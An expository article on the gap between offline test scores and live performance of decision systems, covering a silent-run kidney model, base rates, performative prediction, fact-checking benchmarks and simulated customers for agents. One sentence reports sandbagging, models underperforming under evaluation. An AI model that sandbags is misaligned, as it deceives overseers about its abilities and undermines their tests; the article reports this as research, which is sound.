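# Why synthetic and retrospective tests may not predict how decision systems perform in live use

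## What a test score says about live decisions

Hospitals use software to prompt nurses to call a doctor, courts use it to inform judges' bail decisions, banks use it to buy and sell shares, and online services use chatbots to tell customers whether a refund is due. In each case the software is part of a decision system, which consists of software that makes or informs a choice among actions, together with the people who act on its output. The definition includes the people because the same software can do good in one hospital and none in another where nobody reads its alerts.

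Developers mostly evaluate decision systems before use, on cases written for the test or on records of past decisions. These tests produce a score, such as 95% of cases correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of evidence on general-purpose AI, warns against reading such scores as forecasts of performance in use, which buyers and regulators are tempted to do. It describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and performance in the real world, and concludes that results on benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule) do not by themselves reliably predict real-world behaviour. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examined 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and found that systems with strong benchmark results often failed to be reliably useful. These cases show that a system can score well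 and still perform poorly in use, but they cannot show how common such failures are, since troubled deployments may be more likely to be written up.

### Four kinds of evaluation

A live decision is a choice made in actual use, with real consequences and only the information available at the time. Some evaluations come closer to these conditions than others.

A synthetic test uses statements, cases or dialogues that people or programs wrote for it, and its designers decide which answers count as correct. A retrospective test uses records of past cases whose outcomes the tester already knows. Both are forms of offline evaluation, in which the system's output affects no real decision. In a silent run, the system processes live cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions don't see its output. A randomised live test randomly assigns real cases or users to the system or to an alternative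 and compares the outcomes. Medical researchers call this a trial, and software companies call it an A/B test.

| Evaluation | What it can observe | What it cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test | Whether outputs match the authors' answers, on any case they can think of | How often such cases occur in use; what people would do with the output |
| Retrospective test | Whether outputs match the recorded outcomes of real cases | Outcomes of choices nobody took; faults in the live data; people's reactions |
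| Silent run | Whether live inputs arrive in usable form, and whether outputs match what happens later | Any effect of the output on decisions |
| Randomised live test | The difference in outcomes between the system and the alternative | Events too rare to occur during the test; other places and later years |

A model's score can change greatly between past records and live cases, even when nobody sees its output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and predicts which kidneys are obstructed and will need surgery. The team scored it mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model reached 0.90 on a random fifth of the original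 records. The team then ran it silently in the clinic on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, and its AUC was 0.50. It flagged every kidney as obstructed at the threshold the team had chosen.

The researchers first suspected that the problem came from the patients, who were younger than those in the records and had more obstructions on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney moved the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from a difference between the old and new image files, which no test on the old files alone could have revealed. The original images were processed jpegs and the new ones were pngs. When the team saved the new images as jpegs too, the AUC rose to about 0.85. After retraining on both sets of images, the model reached 0.91 to 0.92 in a second silent run.

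The silent run did not show whether children fare better when doctors see the predictions. Many silent runs establish even less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar technical measures, but far fewer checked the outputs against the clinical facts at the site.

### Two different averages

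The distance between a test score and live performance is easier to see in symbols. Let x stand for the information about a case, f(x) for the system's output, and y for the label, which is the answer or outcome against which the tester scores the output. Over n test cases, the offline score is

S = (1/n) × Σ match(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where "match" equals 1 if output and label agree and 0 if they do not. Other scores, AUC among them, use a different comparison, but all of them compare outputs with labels.

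In live use, people see f(x) and take an action a. An outcome follows, and it has some value u: a patient survives, a borrower repays, a customer loses money. Over m live cases, live performance is

L = (1/m) × Σ u(xⱼ, aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the action people took in case j after they had seen f(xⱼ).

S is calculated without reference to any action, and L without any label. S is a share between 0 and 1, while L may be in lives, dollars or hours. A system can reach S = 1 and change nothing if staff ignore it or would have acted the same way without it. The figure of interest is therefore usually the difference between L with the system and L with the alternative, which a randomised live test estimates directly. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, similarly argues that a clinical model is an intervention, like a drug, and that developers should judge it by its effect on patients.

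### Five conditions for inferring one from the other

Anyone who uses S as evidence about L replaces each part of the second formula with a part of the first, and each replacement requires an assumption.

For a test score to predict live performance, the test cases must resemble the live ones in kind, in difficulty and in the proportion that are positive. The people who build a synthetic test choose that proportion, often for convenience. In a retrospective test, it comes from the one place and period in which the cases were collected.

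For each decision, the test must give the system the *same information*, xᵢ, that it would have had at that moment. A patient's record can contain the result of a blood test that a doctor ordered because the doctor already suspected the illness. If a model reads the whole record, its score then partly reflects the doctor's suspicion. The jpeg files in the kidney study are a milder case, because the clinic's live images showed the same anatomy but reached the model in a form it had not processed before.

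The label y stands in for the value u, so it must record the outcome that matters. A surrogate, meaning a measure used in place of that outcome, can improve while the outcome does not. The label must also be available whatever anyone decided, and often it is not. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge grants release. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation to relieve the obstruction. That label records a decision by surgeons, so a model that matched it perfectly would reproduce their judgement, including any decisions to operate needlessly.

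The test score S counts every correct output in full, as though the right action always followed. In practice, staff may be too busy to respond, may have stopped reading alerts after too many false ones, or may follow a wrong output because a machine produced it. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, calls retrospective validation necessary but incomplete for such reasons, and recommends studies that measure how outputs change clinicians' decisions and patients' outcomes. Reporting guidelines such as CONSORT-AI describe how to report such trials.

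For a test score to predict live performance, the system, the people and their surroundings must behave in use as they did in the test. The system's behaviour can change on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites experiments in which models did worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. More often, people change their behaviour as they learn what the system rewards.

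A test score can still be useful when one of these conditions fails, but it may be too high or too low, and the size of the error is unknown until someone measures it. A randomised live test measures performance without relying on most of these conditions, but only for the place and period it covers, and only if the testers record the outcome that matters.

### The base rate and the meaning of an alarm

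Simple arithmetic shows one way the condition of similar cases can fail. Suppose a developer builds a program that flags assertions it judges false. It flags 95% of false assertions (its sensitivity) and leaves 95% of true ones unflagged (its specificity). The developer tests it on 1,000 synthetic assertions, half of them false. A publisher then runs it on 1,000 live assertions, of which 20 are false.

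| | Synthetic test | Live stream |
|---|---|---|
| False assertions | 500 | 20 |
| True assertions | 500 | 980 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | 19 |
| Wrong alarms | 25 | 49 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 95% | 28% |
| Share of all assertions judged correctly | 95% | 95% |

The checker is exactly as good in the live stream as in the test. What has changed is the base rate, the share of cases in which the thing to be detected is present, which fell from 50% to 2%. With 49 times as many true assertions as false ones, even a small rate of error on the true ones swamps the correct alarms. The share of alarms that are correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), and for sensitivity s, specificity c and base rate p it is

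PPV = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

To bring the live figure back to 95% without changing the sensitivity, the checker would have to raise only one false alarm among the 980 true assertions, a specificity of about 99.9%. Overall accuracy does not reflect the drop in the live figure. It stays at 95%, and a program that never raised an alarm would score 98% on the live stream.

Whether 28% is good enough depends on the use. An editor who rereads only the 68 flagged assertions, instead of all 1,000, finds 19 of the 20 false ones. A website that deletes everything the checker flags removes the same 19 false assertions along with 49 true ones. The example also favors the checker, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity are as high on live material as they were in the test.

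AUC does not depend on the base rate either, so a high AUC can accompany a very low positive predictive value. In the second silent run of the kidney model, 279 of the kidneys came from children with swelling on both sides, and only one was obstructed. The AUC for this group was 0.98, though an AUC based on a single positive case is weak evidence. At the working threshold, the model flagged the obstructed kidney, but its specificity of 58% implies that it also flagged about 117 unobstructed ones.

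### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists recognized long ago that publishing a forecast can change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this idea into machine learning. A prediction is performative when it influences the outcome being predicted. In the paper's example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default even more likely. A performative prediction can also make itself wrong. In *Performative Prediction*, a later review of the field, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe a traffic service that predicts an empty road, which leads drivers to switch to that road and fill it.

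Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the mix of cases and outcomes that results when people act on the predictions of model θ. The performative risk of θ is its average error over D(θ). Existing records, however, come from D(φ), where φ is whatever model or practice was in force when the records arose. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the risk accordingly:

risk of θ in use = risk of θ on D(φ) + [risk of θ on D(θ) − risk of θ on D(φ)]

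A retrospective test estimates the risk, or average loss, of a new system θ on D(φ), the data produced while an earlier system φ was in use. Deploying θ can change how people behave, which changes the data and therefore the risk. The tester cannot estimate that change in risk from records made before deployment unless they also know how people will respond to θ.

The bracket can be positive or negative. In a coin example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, past records contain equal numbers of two types of coin, one landing heads 70% of the time and the other 30%, and a model predicts exactly those chances. Its average squared error on the records is 0.21. If each prediction makes the coin's likelier outcome even more likely, changing the chances of heads to 74% and 26%, the error in use falls to 0.194. If each prediction makes that outcome less likely, changing the chances to 66% and 34%,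 the error rises to 0.226. A lower error is not necessarily better, so accuracy in live use is no substitute for L. In the bank's case, forecasts of default would become more accurate because more customers defaulted.

### Construct, predictive and external validity

Much of the vocabulary for relating test scores to later performance comes from psychologists, who faced the problem decades before software developers did. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out terms that a committee of the American Psychological Association had worked on in the early 1950s. Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score correlates with a criterion that the investigator measures later. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer does not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.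 Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute that people take it to measure, when no single outcome defines that attribute, as with anxiety or an AI model's "reasoning".

External validity is the degree to which a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021), in *External Validity*, trace the term to a 1957 paper on experiments by the psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, specify that the finding should hold for other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. Findley and colleagues distinguish generalising from a sample to the population it came from, and transporting a result to a different population. Transporting is harder, and a hospital that buys a model developed elsewhere relies on it. They also stress that validity is a property of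 an inference, not of a study design, so the same score may support one claim but not another.

Doubts about construct validity have some empirical support. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings by one accuracy score from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks. A good BBQ accuracy score may therefore mostly reflect how well a model reasons.

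Investigators can measure predictive validity without settling each of the five conditions. They give several systems the offline test, observe them all in use, and check whether the systems rank in the same order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) similarly proposes judging rankings of AI agents by how well they predict rankings on material outside the test. Few people have made such comparisons. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), the relation between academic benchmark scores and usefulness in later tasks remains relatively unexplored. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of 84 papers on AI agents, of which 83% reported technical performance, 30% included a human-centred evaluation, and only 15% did both.

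### What offline tests are good for

Because offline tests cost less than randomised trials, *AI as an intervention* recommends silent runs and careful retrospective evaluation before a trial, so that only promising models reach patients. A system that fails straightforward cases offline is not ready for a live test. It is still worth finding out why it failed, since the kidney model's performance fell to chance largely because of a file format.

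Offline tests are also repeatable. Two systems can face identical cases, and a third can face them a year later, whereas live cases never recur. Such comparisons hold up better than the scores themselves. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that model designs that had competed on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, kept the same ranking when researchers retrained them from scratch on ImageNot. ImageNot is a set of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. Accuracy figures, by contrast, do not carry over even between similar datasets. An offline test is thus better evidence that one system beats another than that either is right 95% of the time. However, this evidence compares offline tests only with each other, not with live decisions,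 and it comes from image recognition. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank language models quite differently.

Some situations can be tested only with synthetic cases. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that nobody can evaluate a system on every possible input or condition of use, and a live test covers only what happens while it runs. A developer who wants to know how a chatbot answers someone describing an overdose, or whether a software agent will delete a company's backups, should not wait for the real event. Hundreds of written cases can show that a dangerous failure is possible and which wordings cause it, but not how often it will happen in use, because the people who wrote the cases chose how often the situation arose.

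## Fact-checking systems tested on claims written for the test

A fact-checking system takes a claim, searches a collection of documents for evidence and returns a verdict, which an editor or a website may act on. Developers can test it on claims written for the test or on claims that people spread in public. Comparing the two scores shows how much the system's measured performance depends on who wrote the claims.

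### How annotators made FEVER

FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is a widely used test of invented claims. Fifty annotators wrote its 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). The researchers drew sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. An annotator received one sentence and used it to write short claims, each stating a single fact about the page's subject. The researchers also supplied the opening sentences of any pages linked from that sentence, to allow harder claims.

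Annotators then altered the claims in six ways. They reworded a claim, negated it, made it more general or more specific, or replaced part of it with something similar or dissimilar. Some alterations left a claim true, while others made it false or impossible to check.

In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified either of the first two labels. They knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence, and had to set aside their own knowledge. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because the labels describe only what Wikipedia establishes. When they checked 227 claims themselves, they found only four with the wrong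 label. The test set has equal numbers of each label, so random guessing scores about 33%.

### Clues in the wording

In early trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not". Thorne and colleagues responded with more examples and an interface that highlighted the word, but the habit persisted. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues counted two-word phrases in FEVER's training claims. They found that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the training claims are refuted. For "refused to", "failed to" and "yet to", the figure was 87% to 90%. The annotators had started from true sentences, and adding a negation was the easiest way to make them false.

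A model can learn these phrases and guess the label without using any evidence. Schuster and colleagues measured this by training Google's 2018 language model BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of them correctly, only about eight points behind the leading system that also used the evidence. BERT had already learned from Wikipedia, which might have supplied some of the facts. To check this, they trained a simpler model twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from other text and 54.1% with random ones, so outside knowledge explained little of the result.

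Evidence did still help. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a similar model scored 61.5% from claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. But a high score with evidence does not show what a model does when the evidence and the clues disagree. To find out, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test. For each original claim and its evidence, they wrote a new claim and new evidence that state the opposite fact, then combined all four sentences:

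| | Original evidence: Telemundo is a Spanish-language network | Invented evidence: Telemundo is an English-language network |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim: it is English-language | Refuted | Supported |
| New claim: it is Spanish-language | Supported | Refuted |

Every sentence appears once with each label, so a model that uses only the claim can't score above 50%. The team made 956 such pairs from 239 originals. Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored 56% to 59% on the newly written pairs.

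Clues may not explain the whole drop. Much of the invented evidence contradicts the real world, so a model that relied on remembered facts would also fail. Either way, the models were often not basing their verdicts on the evidence they were given, which is what FEVER was supposed to measure. Later training methods recovered part of the loss, and the best result listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66%.

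The wording of real claims can also give clues to whether they are true. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* reports that on two collections of claims from fact-checking websites, a model did better when given only the claim than when given the accompanying text. But phrases typical of real rumours may remain so for a while, whereas the habits of FEVER's annotators have no counterpart in live use.

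### False claims that no document contradicts

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that FEVER's false claims would still differ from real ones if the clues were removed. Annotators wrote FEVER's refuted claims by altering Wikipedia sentences, so Wikipedia still contains the evidence against them. By contrast, before anybody had checked the rumour that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine, no credible source had a reason to write that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the rumour by finding that people believed it because they wrongly assumed the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

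Glockner and colleagues examined 100 false or mostly false claims that the fact-checking organisations PolitiFact and Snopes had investigated. They set aside 25 that text-based methods could not address, such as claims about doctored images. Of the other 75, the fact-checkers had refuted only 20 (27%) with evidence that directly contradicted the claim. For 49 (65%), they first had to find out what the claim was based on, such as a misread law or a satirical article. A system that searches only for text resembling the claim cannot connect the claim to its source.

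The researchers also found that a test on real claims can hide this difficulty by giving the system information published after the claim was made. MultiFC, a large collection of real claims, includes web search results as evidence, and many of those results are fact-checks of the claim or repeat one. The researchers detected such leaked evidence for 69.7% of its false claims. A model they trained on PolitiFact claims was right 59% of the time when leaked evidence was present and 26% when it was not. Such a test breaks the same-information condition, because nobody has yet fact-checked a new rumour.

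The sample of 75 is small and comes from two English-language organisations, so the 27% is a rough figure. The argument also applies only to systems that work from the claim's content. It would not apply to a software agent that traced a rumour to its origin, as the fact-checkers did.

### Scores on claims that people really made

AVeriTeC, released in 2023, addresses part of this criticism. According to *ClaimCheck* (2025), it contains 4,568 claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, each with questions and answers that justify the verdict. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) explains that AVeriTeC's evidence dates from before the claim, to prevent leaks. The dataset also has a fourth verdict for conflicting or selectively quoted evidence.

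Two studies ran the same systems on both invented and real claims. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model with 9 billion parameters and let it search only passages that annotators had marked as relevant. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine methods that either had to find their own evidence or worked without any, including Sanctuary, the runner-up in a 2025 competition on AVeriTeC.

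| Claims | Origin | Pavlíček and colleagues' model | Sanctuary |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Written for the test | 81% | – |
| FEVER 2.0 | Written to fool fact-checking systems | 74% | – |
| SciFact | Written by scientific experts | – | 70% |
| AVeriTeC | Checked by professional fact-checkers | 65% | 71% |
| ClimateFEVER | Real claims about the climate | – | 45% |
| ClimateCheck | Social media posts about the climate | – | 37% |

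The small model scored 16 points lower on AVeriTeC than on FEVER. Its AVeriTeC score was no better than the 66% that a program would have scored by always answering "refuted". The gap between the two tests doesn't isolate the effect of using real rather than invented claims. AVeriTeC has four possible verdicts, while FEVER has three, and each score is based on about 100 claims that the team had also used during development. A rule that replaced poorly justified verdicts with "not enough information" also lowered the AVeriTeC score by six points.

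Sanctuary's scores suggest that the gap has narrowed on AVeriTeC, the benchmark Sanctuary was built for, but not on real claims in general. Even on AVeriTeC, the 71% overstates its performance, because most of the claims are refuted and Sanctuary did much worse on the rarer verdicts. Its macro-F1, which weights all verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 on SciFact and 0.48 on AVeriTeC.

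Current systems make good use of evidence on AVeriTeC. *ClaimCheck* reports an accuracy of 53% for the language model GPT-4o without evidence and 72% for a system that gives the same model retrieved documents. On ClimateCheck, retrieved evidence made results worse. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024, fell from 54% to 35% when Usmanova and colleagues added documents found by keyword search, and a frontier commercial model also did worse with retrieved evidence. The search often returned the wrong documents because the posts are written in much less formal language than the 394,269 scientific abstracts it searched.

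Much of the difficulty with both kinds of claim is now in finding the evidence. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved documents with the annotators' evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. When Pavlíček and colleagues replaced a few dozen relevant passages with all of Wikipedia or a large web archive, accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Scores fell on FEVER as well as AVeriTeC, so invented claims are easy partly because testers often supply the evidence. The models tested are well behind the strongest of late 2026, which may search much better.

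AVeriTeC is still a retrospective test, and professionals chose its claims because they looked doubtful. A program that scanned everything people post would face a far lower base rate of false claims, so a larger share of its alarms would be wrong.

### Test questions written by language models

Many tests now use language models to write the test items, as annotators did for FEVER. Developers often do this for document question-answering systems, which search an organisation's files and use a language model to answer from the passages they find. Before launch, developers have no users' questions to test the system on, so they have a language model generate some from the files.

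Generated questions that produce the wrong scores can still be used to choose between systems, as long as they rank the systems correctly. Kendall's τ measures how closely the rankings from two sets of questions agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that both sets rank in the same order minus the number they rank in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

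Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared how systems ranked on about 100 human-written and 100 generated questions for each of four document collections. They first varied the search, for example by retrieving one, five or ten passages. On three measures of how closely answers matched a reference, τ averaged between 0.67 and 0.84. With four systems there are six pairs, so 0.67 corresponds to agreement on five of them. They then kept the search fixed and varied which of five language models wrote the answers. The rankings differed substantially, and some values of τ were negative. GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and was one of the five models, so the test may have favoured its style. The researchers did not test for statistical significance because they compared so few systems.

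Generated questions can also overstate how well a system's search works. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied a chatbot for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology, using 1,851 generated questions and 322 that students supplied in a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8; one student wrote "Timetable?". The three search methods compared put the right page among the first five results for 82% to 90% of the generated questions, but for only 53% to 55% of the students' questions.

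The method that scored best on generated questions combined a search by meaning with a search by keywords. On students' questions it scored 52.7%, while the same software without the keyword search scored 54.5% and ran faster. The difference is three questions out of 165, so the loss of keyword search's advantage is a firmer finding than the inverted ranking Kucia and Gawlik report. Students also asked about the same few pages so often that a program that always returned the five most popular pages would have scored 54.5% too.

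The two studies are compatible. Retrieving more passages tends to help with any question, so its benefit appeared on both sets. Keyword search helps when a question contains many keywords, and the students' questions contained few. A ranking based on generated questions is therefore least reliable when the systems differ in how they handle a feature that the generator gets wrong, such as question length or style.

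Better ways of generating queries can reduce the problem. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?* (2026), purely generated queries were too specific and too formal, but those guided by human examples seemed about as realistic to human judges as human-written ones. Realism is only indirect evidence that generated queries would produce the same system rankings as real ones. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) proposes checking this more directly by ranking 27 search systems on real and generated queries and correlating the two rankings.

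### What invented cases are good for

There were practical reasons to invent claims for FEVER. An earlier dataset drawn from fact-checking websites had only 106 claims, too few to train a model. Labels are also easier to establish when the same person controls both the claim and the evidence. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 apparent errors from their four datasets, and both models attributed 38% to a mistaken or debatable label. Developers who invent questions also don't have to collect users' questions, which may reveal private circumstances.

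The strongest argument for invented cases is that they let researchers control what a test varies. Schuster and colleagues had to invent facts, such as Telemundo broadcasting in English, to show that models neglected evidence. No collection of real claims pairs facts with their opposites in this way. A model that fails this test lacks an ability that a fact-checker needs, whatever claims it checks. Passing shows that a model can follow the evidence it is given, but the score does not measure what share of public falsehoods it would catch.

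Generated questions are similarly useful for checking that a system can find pages throughout a collection, including pages that few people ask about. They are of little use for testing when it should decline to answer, because every question comes from a document that answers it. In the Warsaw study, 49% of students' questions had no single page that answered them, often because the answer depended on live or personal information.

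Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch. That is enough to detect a 30-point drop in score, but rarely enough to tell which of two similar systems is better, because a score near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points.

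## Customer-service agents tested on simulated customers

A list of generated questions can test a chatbot that answers one question at a time. A customer-service agent is a language model that can also look up orders and issue refunds. It has to hold a conversation, and the customer's next message depends on what the agent has just asked. Developers therefore often test agents on a simulated user, a language model prompted to play the customer, much as medical researchers test chatbots on simulated patients. The score then depends on both models, although developers usually report it as a measure of the agent alone.

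### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a widely used test from the AI company Sierra, has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database of customers and orders. A model called the simulator plays the customer and receives instructions that the agent never sees.

In one retail task, the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. In the instructions, she is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The only correct outcome is for the agent to return the bottle and tell her the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

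When the conversation ends, a program computes the reward:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Each is otherwise 0. This works only if each task has a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues reworded the instructions after trial runs until they found no ambiguity. The check is fast and needs no human judgement, but an agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still earn a reward of 1.

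### 31 simulators and 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They also had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable. It was lower with four models that developers had trained specially to imitate users or sound human. The researchers attribute the lower rates to those models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

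The simulators also wrote differently from people, as these figures for GPT-4o show:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers tended to disclose more at once than human participants did. In a task about returning an air purifier, the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, an order number. One participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", later had to supply a user ID, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, said it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns.

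Some simulators used the language of uncertainty and clarification more than people did, and others used it less. GPT-4o hedged twice as often as people, even when its instructions were unambiguous. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, rarely hedged and expressed certainty in 10.6% of its messages, compared with 1.0% for people.

People also pushed back more than simulated customers did. In one airline task, the agent found a reservation for the wrong trip. The participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to it anyway. The researchers counted such behaviour by matching words and phrases, so the rates are approximate and include complaints unrelated to any error by the agent.

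A language model can also act as an LLM judge, grading another system's output. Zhou and colleagues gave participants and models the same survey about the agent and examined GPT-5.1's answers in detail. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than participants did on human-likeness (by 1.11 points on a three-point scale) and on willingness to use the agent again (by 0.83 points on a five-point scale). It was slightly harsher than participants on whether the agent had completed the task.

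The automatic reward did not match people's judgements well either. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those with a reward of 1. It isn't clear which measure to trust, because a customer may not notice that the agent changed the wrong item, and the program rejects any solution its developers did not foresee. *GAUGE* (2026) also found no correlation between users' approval and task success, so an LLM judge that agrees with people's ratings may still rank agents wrongly.

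### The same agent with different simulators

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 retail tasks and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake this nine-point difference for progress. The size of the gap is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of up to 3.5 points. Sonnet 4.5's training data may also have included the benchmark's tasks.

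The researchers then compared simulated customers with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran GPT-4o as both agent and customer five times on each retail task, and took three tasks at each possible success rate from 0% to 100%. They measured the mismatch with a calibration error:

E = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the agent's success rate with simulated customers at difficulty level i, hᵢ is its success rate with people, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

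For American participants, E was 15.1 points. The average success rates were fairly close, at 50.0% with the simulator and 45.2% with people, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

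Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times may succeed on the sixth attempt, so in a fresh set of simulated conversations the agent would also have scored above 0% on the hardest tasks and below 100% on the easiest. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a perfect simulator would still have an E of about 8.6 points. This effect explains little of the drop from 60% to 39%, though that drop was measured on only three tasks.

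It also does not explain the differences between groups, since all participants drew from the same 18 tasks. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of those by Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. The gap in success remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Because race and dialect coincided in this sample, the study cannot separate their effects. Differences in success between countries were not statistically significant.

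The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator to see who was responsible. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with the simulator. Some of the human mistakes may have occurred because participants were acting out a script about purchases they never made, whereas real customers usually know what they bought. Both studies may therefore understate how well the agents would do with real customers, which would make the simulators look more lenient than they are.

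Attempts to fix the simulator by changing its instructions have had mixed results. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration, its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues told their simulator to be less polite, which reduced the calibration error for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it for speakers of Standard American English.

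### Why the task reward misses a bad simulator

A simulator can also fail by not following the benchmark's instructions. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) paired one agent, GPT-5.5, with seven simulators on 375 tasks from later versions of τ-bench. The agent's mean reward ranged from .644 when GPT-5.4-mini simulated the customer to .796 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

Jain and Sandhu checked the simulators separately from the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each task's private instructions into about six criteria and then judged whether the simulator had met them. A simulator passed only if it met every criterion that applied. The simulator failed in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded.

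The program computes the reward from the final database and the agent's messages, so a simulator's mistake lowers the reward only if it changes one of those. When simulators abandoned the customer's goal, the agent's success rate was 51.5 points lower on average, so the reward does reflect that mistake. Premature disclosure was much more common but was associated with a success rate only 4.3 points lower.

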